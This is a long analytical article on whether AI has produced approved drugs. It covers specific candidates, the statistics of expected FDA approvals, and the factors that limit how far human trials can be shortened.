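Moderna and Merck are testing a cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, that doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual definitions. Doctors remove a patient's tumour, and a laboratory compares its DNA with DNA from the patient's healthy cells. A tumour may have hundreds of mutations, some of which produce abnormal protein fragments that the immune system could learn to recognise. A machine-learning model predicts which fragments are most likely to provoke an immune response. Moderna then makes an mRNA vaccine that carries instructions for up to 34 of those fragments.

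In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine had met its main goal in a phase 3 trial in melanoma, a skin cancer. Patients who received it with Merck's existing drug Keytruda went longer without the cancer returning than patients who received Keytruda alone. There had been signs of the same benefit in an earlier trial with 157 patients. Even with an eight-month priority review, approval before spring 2027 would be unusually quick.

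Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but class it as decision-making for individual patients rather than drug development as a whole. That distinction is reasonable, because the AI makes a choice within a product that people designed. They invented the vaccine technology, decided how many fragments to include and worked out how to deliver the mRNA.

But if an AI-designed drug is one whose molecule AI mainly generated or chose, this vaccine arguably fits better than zasocitinib. Human chemists settled on a single structure for zasocitinib, while each vaccine patient gets a different molecule, and software largely decides what it contains. The software also picks the targets, since each fragment in the vaccine is something for the immune system to attack.

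However, the trial didn't measure how much the AI contributed, because it compared patients who got the vaccine with patients who didn't. A simpler rule for picking the vaccine's fragments might have worked nearly as well. To find out, the companies would need another group of patients whose vaccines contained fragments picked by such a rule.

### Candidates that failed

Drugs have failed after AI did each of the first three jobs. REC-994, from the American company Recursion, came from screening. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Scientists took human cells, switched off a gene linked to the disease, treated the cells with about 2,100 known compounds and used software to find those that made the cells look healthier. One of these compounds became REC-994.

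In a phase 2 trial, 62 patients took one of two doses of Recursion's drug or a placebo for a year. Recursion announced in September 2024 that the drug was safe and that brain scans suggested smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose, though neither patients nor doctors had noticed an improvement. The apparent effect on lesions disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. The trial was about the size of rentosertib's and lasted four times as long, so its outcome is a good reason to be cautious about rentosertib's early figures.

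BenevolentAI, the company that suggested baricitinib, was less successful with a drug of its own. Its software identified a family of proteins called Trk receptors as a target in eczema, and the company developed BEN-2293, an ointment that blocks them. In 2023 it reported that the ointment was safe in a phase 2 trial of 91 patients but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. Drugs that fail in phase 2 usually fail because they don't work well enough.

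Verge Genomics had a similar disappointment with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. Its candidate VRG50635, which it identified using AI, never got beyond an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Nearly every drug that companies have tried for ALS has failed, so this failure is weak evidence against AI in particular.

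EXS-21546 failed for a different reason. The British company Exscientia used AI to design it for a known target, a receptor through which tumours hold back immune cells. The molecule met its design goals, but Exscientia stopped the work in 2023, during an early trial in cancer patients, because it concluded that it would be difficult to find a dose that was both effective and safe.

These cases show that a drug can fail in people even when the AI has done what its developers asked. They are too few to show whether AI-designed drugs fail more or less often than others.

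### What could come next

Sources disagree even on how many AI-designed drugs are in late testing. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* says that only one, rentosertib, has reached phase 3. AIAIAI.FYI lists three that have reached at least phase 3: rentosertib, zasocitinib and GB-0895.

GB-0895, from the American company Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody for severe asthma. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps set off inflammation in the airways. An approved asthma drug already targets the same protein. Generate says it used AI to optimise the antibody to bind very tightly and last longer in the body. Patients get an injection every six months. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two phase 3 trials, the first of which began treating patients in January 2026. According to the trial registry, the main results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029.

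The table gives the position in early December 2026 under different definitions.

| What AI must have done | Has the FDA approved one? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested a new use for an old drug | Arguably yes, in 2022 | Baricitinib for COVID-19 |
| Helped design the molecule, counting simulation | Arguably yes, in the 1990s | Dorzolamide |
| Helped design the molecule, counting only machine learning | No agreed case | Zasocitinib, FDA decision due by the end of March 2027 |
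| Chosen the contents for each patient | No | Intismeran autogene, successful phase 3 trial |
| Found the target and generated the molecule | No | Rentosertib, phase 3 results due in 2029 |

The third row is uncertain because drug companies have used machine learning for many years to predict things like whether a compound will dissolve or damage the liver. Some approved drugs have probably benefited from this without anyone advertising it. The claim that no AI-designed drug has been approved is therefore safest when it covers only drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI, and weakest when it covers every drug that AI helped develop.

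Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs, is much further behind. In January 2025 he hoped to have a drug in human trials by the end of that year. The target later moved to the end of 2026, and by 25 November the company still had not given a drug to a person, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. Dogum notes that on 17 November the company announced new funding to move its drugs towards trials and reported good results from laboratory and animal work in cancer and immune diseases.

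A one-year delay is common in drug development and does not mean the technology has failed, but it matters for a ten-year forecast. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to go from an identified compound to an FDA decision. If Isomorphic chose a compound in 2026 and moved at the same speed, its first drug would reach an FDA decision around 2033.

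## What the lack of an approved AI-designed drug shows

Whether the lack of an approved AI-designed drug counts against AI depends on how many approvals people should have expected by now. Those who cite it rarely spell out their reasoning, but they must be assuming roughly that if AI made drug candidates much better, or got them to patients much faster, the FDA would have approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026. It hasn't, at least under the stricter definitions, so they conclude that AI has done neither.

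The part about speed is weak, because AI companies mostly save time in the laboratory. Insilico took only 12 to 18 months to find each of its 22 candidates, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Such candidates can start phase 1 sooner, but then go through trials at the ordinary pace.

That leaves quality. If AI-discovered candidates were twice as likely to win approval as others, would anyone be able to tell yet?

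### How many approvals to expect

The expected number of approvals is a sum over the years in which candidates entered trials:

expected approvals = Σ (candidates entering that year) × (likelihood of approval) × (share of successful drugs approved by now)

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known count of candidates by reviewing the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that they found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. Those are totals, so the yearly figures in the table below are assumed. They add up to 75, and they rise steeply because *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that most types of AI-discovered candidate became more common after 2020.

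The timing in the table is based on *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023), which measured how long 340 new drugs took to get from the application to start human testing to FDA approval. The median was 7.0 years for drugs that used one of the FDA's faster routes and 8.3 years for the rest. The middle half of the first group took between 4.8 and 9.0 years, and the middle half of the second took between 6.5 and 11.4. The table combines the two groups, uses linear interpolation between these points and assumes that no drug wins approval in its first two years.

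| Year of entry | Candidates (assumed) | Share of successes approved by November 2026 | Approvals at 6.7% | Approvals at 13.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 81% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2016 | 2 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2017 | 2 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2018 | 4 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2019 | 4 | 48% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2020 | 7 | 35% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2021 | 14 | 26% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2022 | 19 | 18% | 0.23 | 0.46 |
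| 2023 | 22 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Total | 75 | | 1.3 | 2.7 |

If AI-designed drugs had the industry's usual likelihood of approval, we should expect 1.3 approvals by now. Doubling that likelihood would raise the expected number to 2.7, a difference of between one and two drugs. Later candidates have little effect on these totals, since another 30 entering trials in 2024 would add only 0.06 to the lower one.

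The method's predictions are reasonably close to the approval rate for a real group of drugs. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* (Hutchinson, Carlisle and colleagues, 2021) followed 120 cancer drugs for eight years from their first trial of effectiveness, and 13 of them (10.8 percent) won approval. The same kind of calculation, starting from phase 2, predicts about 10 percent. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the calculation uses success rates for all diseases and the study covered only cancer.

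If AI has not changed the success rate, the expected number of approvals is 1.3, and the chance of seeing none is about 26 percent under a Poisson model. If AI has doubled the success rate, the expected number is 2.7, and the chance of seeing none is about 7 percent. The lack of an approval therefore favours the view that AI changed nothing by nearly four to one, but that ratio depends heavily on the assumptions.

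| Assumption | Expected at 6.7% | Expected at 13.4% | Chance of no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 1.3 | 2.7 | 26% or 7% |
| Same number of entries every year | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9% or 1% |
| Ten repurposed drugs removed | 0.9 | 1.8 | 40% or 16% |
| Every approval three years later | 0.3 | 0.7 | 71% or 50% |

The second row makes the missing approval look much worse for AI, but it contradicts the reported growth after 2020.

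The third row matters because Jayatunga and colleagues counted old drugs with a new use as AI-discovered. Such drugs dominated the pipeline early on and still made up about 15 percent of it in 2023, or roughly ten drugs. AI did not design them, but they have had the most time to win approval. The row assumes that all ten entered trials before 2020.

The last row uses a longer estimate of development time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval for 2011 to 2020, about three years longer than the typical drug took in the data from Wong and colleagues. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 7.9 years, closer to the shorter estimate, but covered only nine companies.

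The success rate is also uncertain. Schuhmacher and colleagues found a rate of 14.3 percent for leading companies, which is slightly higher than the "doubled" rate, so the last column of the first table could also describe ordinary drugs counted differently.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027 and people agree to count it as an AI-designed drug, the odds against a doubling fall from nearly four to one to just under two to one.

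The lack of approvals is stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement. If half of all AI-discovered candidates succeeded, we would expect about ten approvals by now, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 10,000. Even if every approval took three years longer than assumed, that chance would be only 7 percent. So the AI tools that companies used for these candidates almost certainly didn't solve drug development.

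But those tools are old. About 70 percent of the expected total in the first table comes from candidates that entered trials by 2021. Developers chose most of these candidates before AlphaFold's predictions became freely available in July 2021, and long before today's language models existed.

### Success rates in phase 1 and phase 2

Trial results arrive years before approvals, so they should give an earlier indication of how AI-designed drugs are performing. By December 2023, 24 of the candidates that Jayatunga and colleagues identified had completed phase 1, and 21 of them (about 88 percent) had succeeded. Ten had completed phase 2, and four (40 percent) had succeeded, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

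With so few trials, the true rates could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 68 to 97 percent for phase 1 and 12 to 74 percent for phase 2. The phase 2 result would not be surprising if AI-discovered candidates succeeded at the industry's rate of 28 percent, or at twice that rate. At 28 percent, four or more of ten candidates would succeed about 30 percent of the time. At 56 percent, four or fewer would succeed about 24 percent of the time.

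The comparison also depends on which figure represents the industry. Against Citeline's 47 percent, the phase 1 result looks excellent. Against the FDA's older estimate of about 70 percent, which AIAIAI.FYI repeats, it looks good, but chance could just barely explain it. For phase 2, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* treats 40 percent as the historical average and therefore reports no improvement, while the investment data company PitchBook uses 29 percent and reports an improvement.

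The most optimistic reading of these figures is PitchBook's estimate, reported by BioSpace, that the likelihood of approval could rise from about 8 to 18 percent if the early results persist. Combining the AI rates for phases 1 and 2 with Citeline's rates for the last two stages gives nearly the same answer (0.875 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.918 = 17.7 percent). More of the gain comes from phase 1 than from phase 2. The estimate also assumes that the extra candidates that pass phase 1 are as good as those that would have passed anyway.

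This assumption is questionable. Larger companies now weed out weak candidates in phase 1, but a small AI company with only two or three candidates has less reason to do so. Its phase 1 success rate could be higher simply because it is less selective.

The 2026 figures from the IQVIA Institute are partial evidence against that objection. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75 percent success rate in phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially higher than programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. He argues that if AI companies were merely letting weak candidates through, more of them should have failed in phase 2, but the phase 2 success rate was about the same as for the other small companies.

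This is better evidence than the 2024 analysis, because the comparison group is more similar and IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI. The sample is still small, and Roland says there are too few phase 3 results to analyse. The industry-wide success rate did not change from the year before. If a 75 percent phase 1 success rate held and later stages stayed at Citeline's rates, the likelihood of approval would be 10.6 percent, an increase of more than half but well short of double.

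*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, gives a less favourable update. It concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress through trials at rates similar to other compounds, though it is too early to be sure. One of its examples is DSP-1181, whose developers stopped work after phase 1 even though the drug appeared safe.

### Why the success rates may be too high

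*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that companies choose whether to disclose their results and are more likely to report successes. The 40 percent success rate in phase 2 is based on only ten trials, so two unreported failures would reduce it to 33 percent.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. In May 2025 Recursion shelved three candidates after merging with Exscientia. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes this as cost-cutting, while the company called it "data-driven". The 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes Exscientia's earlier decision to stop EXS-21546 to disappointing data from a competitor, not to the company's doubts about dosing. Excluding two of the six phase 2 failures as business decisions would raise the success rate from 40 to 50 percent.

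The choice of targets may matter most. AI companies have often worked on proteins that other drugs had already shown to be good targets. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues argue that programmes aimed at these proteins are less likely to run into safety problems or trouble with how the body handles the drug. AI might then get credit for a good phase 1 result that was mostly due to a familiar target.

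The cancer drugs that Hutchinson and colleagues followed indicate roughly how large this effect is. They called a drug novel if no earlier drug of the same type and mechanism had reached phase 3. Only five of the 71 novel drugs (7 percent) won approval within eight years, compared with eight of the other 49 (16 percent). The numbers are small, but a difference that large could make the success rate appear to double even if AI contributed nothing.

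The rest of the industry also concentrates on familiar targets, which makes the bias harder to measure. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, found that about a quarter of drug-target pairings in 2024 involved 37 targets. Each of those targets had more than 50 drugs in development (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). A fair test would compare AI-discovered candidates with others aimed at equally well-known targets.

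### What each side can conclude

Under several plausible assumptions, even a doubled success rate would have had a fair chance of producing no approval yet, so the lack of one cannot show that AI fails at drug discovery. Critics can still reasonably hold companies to their promises. Primack and Rychlewski quote researchers who point out that many AI proponents said development times would become meaningfully shorter, and nothing in the approval record shows that they have.

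The record also does not support a forecast of mass cures. The 75 candidates will eventually produce about ten approved drugs if the likelihood of approval really is 13.4 percent, or about five at the ordinary rate. Many approved drugs are also only modest improvements. Hutchinson and colleagues report that a standard scoring system rated the benefit of only four of the 13 approved cancer drugs as intermediate or substantial.

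Amodei's answer to Leiden's evidence also applies here, since none of these candidates came from powerful AI. But for the same reason, he can't use the good phase 1 results as evidence for his forecast.

### Results that would tell more

The most useful results would be phase 2 successes on targets that no earlier drug had proved, which require an AI company to be right about what drives the disease. Shaywitz and Bender co-wrote the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper that called AI's clinical impact disappointing. The paper compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of development, and better clinical success, especially around phase 2, had the largest effect. Much of the work on AI still goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Chemists already know more than a million biologically active molecules, but only thousands of drugs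 have reached the market.

With about 20 completed phase 2 programmes, researchers could usually detect a doubling of the success rate from 28 to 56 percent. But they would need a complete list of programmes, drawn up before the results were known, and a suitable comparison rate, which for new targets is probably below 28 percent. They would also need to know whether each drug reached its target in the patient's body. Shaywitz points out that even when the target is right, a drug can fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed.

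Approvals will become more informative with time. By November 2029, the same 75 candidates should have produced 2.7 approvals at the ordinary rate or 5.5 at double that rate. If none had been approved by then, it would be hard to argue that AI had improved the odds of approval.

A larger number of approvals would be less conclusive, because AI also lets companies start more projects. If companies tested twice as many candidates at the old success rate, they would eventually win twice as many approvals but also pay for twice as many failures. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology, expects the coming abundance of candidates to make the industry less productive.

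## Whether testing in people can be made shorter

Yancopoulos doubts that AI will cut 15 years of drug development to five, and Ricks thinks randomised trials take longer than any other part of the work. Both are relying on some simple arithmetic. If AI speeds up one part of a process and leaves another part alone, the second part soon accounts for nearly all the time:

total time = time AI cannot shorten + (remaining time ÷ speed-up)

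Of Yancopoulos's 15 years, human testing takes seven, a figure Newsroom America reports from *MIT Technology Review*, and FDA review takes about one. The other seven go to finding a target, designing a molecule and testing it in animals. If AI makes this earlier work ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total is 8 + 7/10, or 8.7 years, and no further speedup of that work could bring it below eight.

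To reach patients by Amodei's roadshow deadline of late 2036, a cure would have to enter trials by about the end of 2028, and researchers would have to start work on it by spring 2028. Even those dates may be too late, because at the average pace of 2025 the cure would have to be entering trials now.

But seven years is how long human testing takes today, which may be much longer than it has to take.

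### Speed and success rates

Faster testing brings each drug to patients sooner but does not change how many succeed. Suppose companies start testing 1,000 candidates every year from January 2027, with a 6.7 percent likelihood of approval and eight years from phase 1 to approval. Only the candidates that start testing in 2027 and 2028 could win approval by the end of 2036. The table compares two improvements, leaving out drugs already in trials.

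| Change | Approvals by end of 2036 | Approvals by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 804 |
| Testing takes two years less | 268 | 938 |
| Likelihood of approval doubles | 268 | 1,608 |

By 2036 the two improvements are equally good. By 2046 the higher success rate has doubled the number of new drugs, while the shorter trials have increased it by only 17 percent. Speed matters most to someone with a deadline, like Amodei, but the success rate matters more for patients over the longer run.

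Failed trials also take up the time of patients and hospital staff, and account for about three quarters of the cost of a new drug. Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that the industry spends some $140 billion a year on human testing. One executive she quotes, whose company sells simulated trials, argues that drugmakers should worry less about speeding up trials and more about running fewer that fail.

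In July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT used one such simulation to predict that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would have little benefit. The real trial missed its goal in September. The company got five of six predictions right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time. Avoiding a bad trial also does not show which drug would work.

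AI may need faster trials before it can improve the success rate much. Teslo points out in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals. To predict what happens in people, they need data from people, and small early trials are the best place to collect it. She therefore wants many more of these trials to be run, and to start sooner.

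### Where the years go

Much of the delay comes before anyone takes a dose. The US health department's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) reports that companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to filing an application for human tests. The FDA's check of the application takes another 30 days. Ethics approval and contract negotiations can then take up to 13 more months before the first patient enrols. The National Cancer Institute recommends that hospitals take no more than 90 days to get ready for a trial, but some take more than 160. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of the company submitting its final plan.

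Some of the delay in human trials comes from negotiation and planning rather than biology. AI can draft the documents, but hospitals and companies still have to agree on a budget, which takes from two weeks to several months. Companies also delay trials by changing their plans, and an HHS study found that 45 percent of these changes were at least partly avoidable.

Recruitment is the next big delay, averaging 16.3 months in 2025, and AI has already increased enrollment in one trial. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers randomly divided 4,476 possible participants in a heart failure trial into two groups. Staff screened one group's records in the usual way and the other's with help from a language model. The trial enrolled 35 people from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the other. If a gain like that held everywhere, average recruitment time would fall by more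 than seven months. It probably would not hold in rare diseases, where recruitment is hard because there are few patients.

Simpler rules can save even more time. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial enrolled more than 11,000 COVID-19 patients in under three months. It used short forms, ordinary hospital staff and a single plan for testing several drugs. About 100 days after the team began planning, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Hospitals were full of suitable patients and the main result took only 28 days to observe, so most trials could not match this pace, but many could use similarly simple paperwork.

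Follow-up is much harder to shorten, because its length depends on how quickly the disease progresses. Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and 83.7 percent of its phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are uncommon and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development despite the high success rate.

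Companies can save time by combining trial phases. Merck began testing the cancer drug Keytruda in a small phase 1 trial in 2011 and, when tumours shrank, expanded the trial to more than 1,200 patients. The FDA approved it in September 2014, less than four years after the first dose. This works best when a drug's benefit shows early. Otherwise a company risks enrolling hundreds of people at the wrong dose.

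Manufacturing can delay a trial. Before phase 1, companies have to show that the drug stays stable in storage, and some collect more than six months of data when a short trial needs much less. Cell therapies add a delay for each patient. Vertex's Casgevy takes up to six months to make and test after doctors collect the patient's cells. Better factories might shorten that, but there is a limit to how fast cells can grow, even with AI.

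Speeding up FDA review, the last step, would save the least time. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers for selected drugs, which it aimed to review in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Even if every drug got a voucher, the 15-year path would shorten by only about ten months.

### An Alzheimer's trial and a gonorrhoea pill

How much of the seven years AI could remove depends heavily on the disease. The A4 study tested whether the antibody solanezumab could delay memory loss from Alzheimer's in older people who had no symptoms but had amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. It began in 2014, took more than three years to enrol 1,169 people and then treated each of them for about four and a half years. In March 2023 the researchers reported that the drug did not work. With instant recruitment they would have learned this in 2018 or 2019, but not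 sooner, because the treatment would still have taken four and a half years.

Zoliflodacin is a single-dose treatment for gonorrhoea, and doctors can check whether it has cleared the infection about six days later. But 12 years passed between its first human trial in 2013 and its FDA approval in December 2025. The phase 3 trial took about four years to recruit and test 930 patients, partly because the pandemic interrupted it. Since each patient's result takes less than a week, better organisation and more money could in principle have shortened nearly all of those 12 years.

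For infections like this one, Yancopoulos and Ricks accurately describe the current system, and Amodei is right that it could be much faster. Their objection is strongest for diseases that develop slowly, as three of the four Amodei named in the roadshow video (cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's) often do.

### Amodei's reply

In his 2024 essay, Amodei accepts that bureaucracy delays trials, but he thinks they are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so companies need huge studies to measure a small benefit. He says drugs that work very well, such as the COVID-19 vaccines, get through faster, and he expects such a drug to take about a year from start to finish. He thinks a few attempts at each problem would be enough. In a 2026 interview that Teslo discusses, he again suggested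 trials of about one year.

Basic statistics supports part of this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of proof, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each of two groups:

n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

A trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. If patients' scores on a symptom scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, each group needs 400 patients when the drug improves scores by 2 points and 100 when it improves them by 4. At the average pace, recruitment would take about 16 months with the smaller effect and four with the larger.

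The formula does not make the benefit appear any sooner, and it does not account for safety. Smaller trials are more likely to miss rare side effects. Regulators might accept that risk for a fatal cancer, but not for a pill that healthy people would take for decades to prevent dementia.

The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of the argument. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March 2020, and the FDA allowed emergency use on 18 December, which matches Amodei's figure of nine months. Full approval came in January 2022, more than 22 months after the first dose.

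The size of the benefit clearly helped. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of those who got a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight of those who got the vaccine. Far fewer cases would have been convincing. If only 20 people had fallen ill and 19 of them had received the placebo, a useless vaccine would have had about a one in 50,000 chance of doing so well. By then the FDA was mainly waiting for safety data, since it wanted at least half the participants to be followed for two months after their last dose. Amodei's view that the vaccines could have come sooner is therefore reasonable, though whether to accept less safety data for a vaccine meant for billions of people is a judgement about risk.

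But the vaccines had advantages that a cure for Alzheimer's would not. The virus was spreading so quickly that enough volunteers caught it within months to give a result. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Protection also began within weeks of the first dose. Suppose 3 percent of the people in a dementia trial would normally fall ill each year. With 1,000 people in each group, a drug that worked immediately and perfectly would lead to 30 cases in the untreated group and none in the treated group in the first year, which is conclusive. But if the drug could only help people whose brains were still undamaged, those who were about to fall ill would do so anyway, and the groups might look the same for years.

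Drugs with very large effects give a fairer picture of what is possible without a pandemic.

| Drug | Main result | First human dose to FDA approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gleevec, for a type of leukaemia | Normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients at effective doses | Just under 3 years (1998–2001) |
| Trikafta, for cystic fibrosis | Lung function 14 percentage points better than with placebo | About 3 years (2016–2019) |
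| Casgevy, for sickle cell disease | No severe pain crisis for a year in 29 of 31 patients | About 4.5 years (2019–2023) |

All three were much faster than average, so Amodei is right that strong effects speed things up, but none came close to one year. They also targeted diseases whose molecular cause scientists already knew, and Gleevec and Trikafta control their diseases without curing them. Casgevy, the closest to a cure, took the longest, partly because doctors had to watch patients for at least a year to see whether the pain crises had stopped.

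A strong effect does not always help this much. The osteoporosis drug Prolia reduced spinal fractures by 68 percent, but its main trial still followed 7,868 women for three years.

Much of the dispute depends on these times. The table puts them into the formula and still assumes that the seven years of work before human trials can be done ten times faster.

| Human testing and review | Total time | Latest start of trials for a cure by late 2036 |
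|---|---|---|
| 8 years, as in the first example | 8.7 years | End of 2028 |
| 4.5 years, like Casgevy | 5.2 years | Mid-2032 |
| 3 years, like Gleevec and Trikafta | 3.7 years | End of 2033 |
| 1 year, as Amodei expects | 1.7 years | End of 2035 |

If AI regularly produced drugs as good as Gleevec for well-understood targets, it would beat the five years that Yancopoulos ruled out. But Amodei's forecast also allows for a few attempts. Three consecutive attempts at 3.7 years each would take 11 years and miss his deadline, while three at 1.7 years would take about five. Failed attempts usually end sooner than successful ones, so this calculation exaggerates the gap a little. Still, his forecast for difficult diseases depends on something close to the one-year figure, and the evidence for that figure is weak outside emergencies.

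### Surrogate endpoints

When a disease progresses slowly, researchers can save years by using a surrogate endpoint. Tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood may respond within weeks, long before researchers can tell whether patients live longer or avoid a complication. Surrogates can also change what companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

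A drug may improve a surrogate measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed this saved lives. A large American trial called CAST then randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo (63 of 755, compared with 26 of 743).

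AI might have made the same mistake. The extra heartbeats did predict death, and an AI that studied only patients' records would have found the same link. Only a trial that gave patients these drugs and counted deaths could show that suppressing the heartbeats this way was harmful.

Alzheimer's research has had a milder version of this problem, involving amyloid. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although only one of its two large trials had found a benefit to patients. Its maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024. A reliable early measure would help Alzheimer's prevention more than almost any other change discussed in this section, because it could shorten a trial from five years or more to one or two.

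AI could help find such measures by searching old trials. Transformer points out that this is partly circular, because the data that would show whether a measure is reliable must come from human trials that run at today's speed. Sometimes the data already exist, but using AI to analyze them would still require permission from the companies that own them. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. She blames the delay on data scattered across companies, a lack of funding and a slow approval process, rather than on the science.

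### What the FDA has changed

Amodei wants regulators to prepare for drugs that work unusually well. In a 2026 essay on AI policy, quoted by Transformer, he asks them not to adopt "a posture of excessive skepticism" towards such drugs. The FDA has been loosening several rules anyway, partly because early trials have been moving to China and Australia.

Many of the changes affect the period before human testing. In December 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would reduce animal safety studies for monoclonal antibodies, a common type of protein drug. In June 2026 it clarified how little manufacturing data a company needs for a first human trial. According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), companies that submit only what is necessary can save six to 12 months. These changes make the formula's tenfold speed-up more plausible,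 because it assumed that AI could compress everything before trials. AI cannot shorten a six-month storage test, so the tenfold figure is unrealistic unless regulators drop unnecessary tests of this kind.

The agency is also trying out a new way to prepare INDs, the applications to start human tests. On 15 September FDA (2026) announced the final design of its Expedited IND Pilot and began accepting companies. In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reported significant interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Under the June proposal, universities and other outside experts would advise companies on each part of the application, and the FDA could start reading finished parts early. But its 30-day clock would start only once the application was complete, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer*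 (2026), and working with the advisers would itself take time. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) cautioned in June that the expected time saving was a policy goal nobody had yet demonstrated.

The best-known change came in February 2026, when the FDA moved from two main phase 3 trials to one, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. But Ropes & Gray note that June's draft guidance lists a single trial with confirmatory evidence as the first option without explicitly making it the default. The agency expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong supporting evidence, such as results from a related disease. It had already approved many new drugs based on one main trial, so the draft may change less than the announcement suggested.

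The change will probably save more money than time. Companies often run their two phase 3 trials side by side, as Takeda did with zasocitinib, so dropping one does not make the other finish sooner. A useless drug is also much more likely to pass one trial by chance than two. A single trial that guarded against this as well as two do would need about twice as many patients as an ordinary one, which would cancel most of the saving unless the drug works very well or the FDA accepts weaker evidence. For the powerful drugs that Amodei expects, one trial could well be enough.

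Two other changes could shorten trials more directly. Revised draft guidance from June encourages master protocols, in which one trial tests several drugs or covers several diseases under a shared plan, much as RECOVERY did. The agency is also considering a rule that would require trials run at many hospitals to use a single ethics board, which could remove part of the 13 months that American companies can lose before their first patient enrols.

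## What drugmakers use AI for now

Most of the executives who disputed Amodei's timetable already use AI widely in their companies, mainly to do familiar work faster and more cheaply. Soriot gave a typical account on CNBC's *Mad Money* on 5 June, five months before he called talk of curing cancer a little premature. ChemDiv's *AI Drug Discovery and Development Boosts Phase 3 Success, Says AZ CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The value of AI in our industry is productivity improvement."

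In May he had said that AI was already having a "real, measurable impact" at AstraZeneca, Potter reports. In September, BioSpace quoted Pam Cheng, who runs the company's global operations, as speaking of "measurable efficiencies", but neither executive gave a measurement. Many of the figures that drug executives give are estimates, targets or counts of how much they use AI.

### Choosing targets

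To choose targets, companies give a model data about people or cells, such as DNA sequences and health records, and get back a ranked list of proteins that may drive a disease. Amgen began preparing for this in 2012, when it bought deCODE, a company with genetic data on nearly everyone in Iceland. In Bain's *AI and the Future of Pharma with Bob Bradway, CEO of Amgen*, Bradway says he hoped the data would reveal targets that were more likely to succeed, and expected that AI would one day make sense of it.

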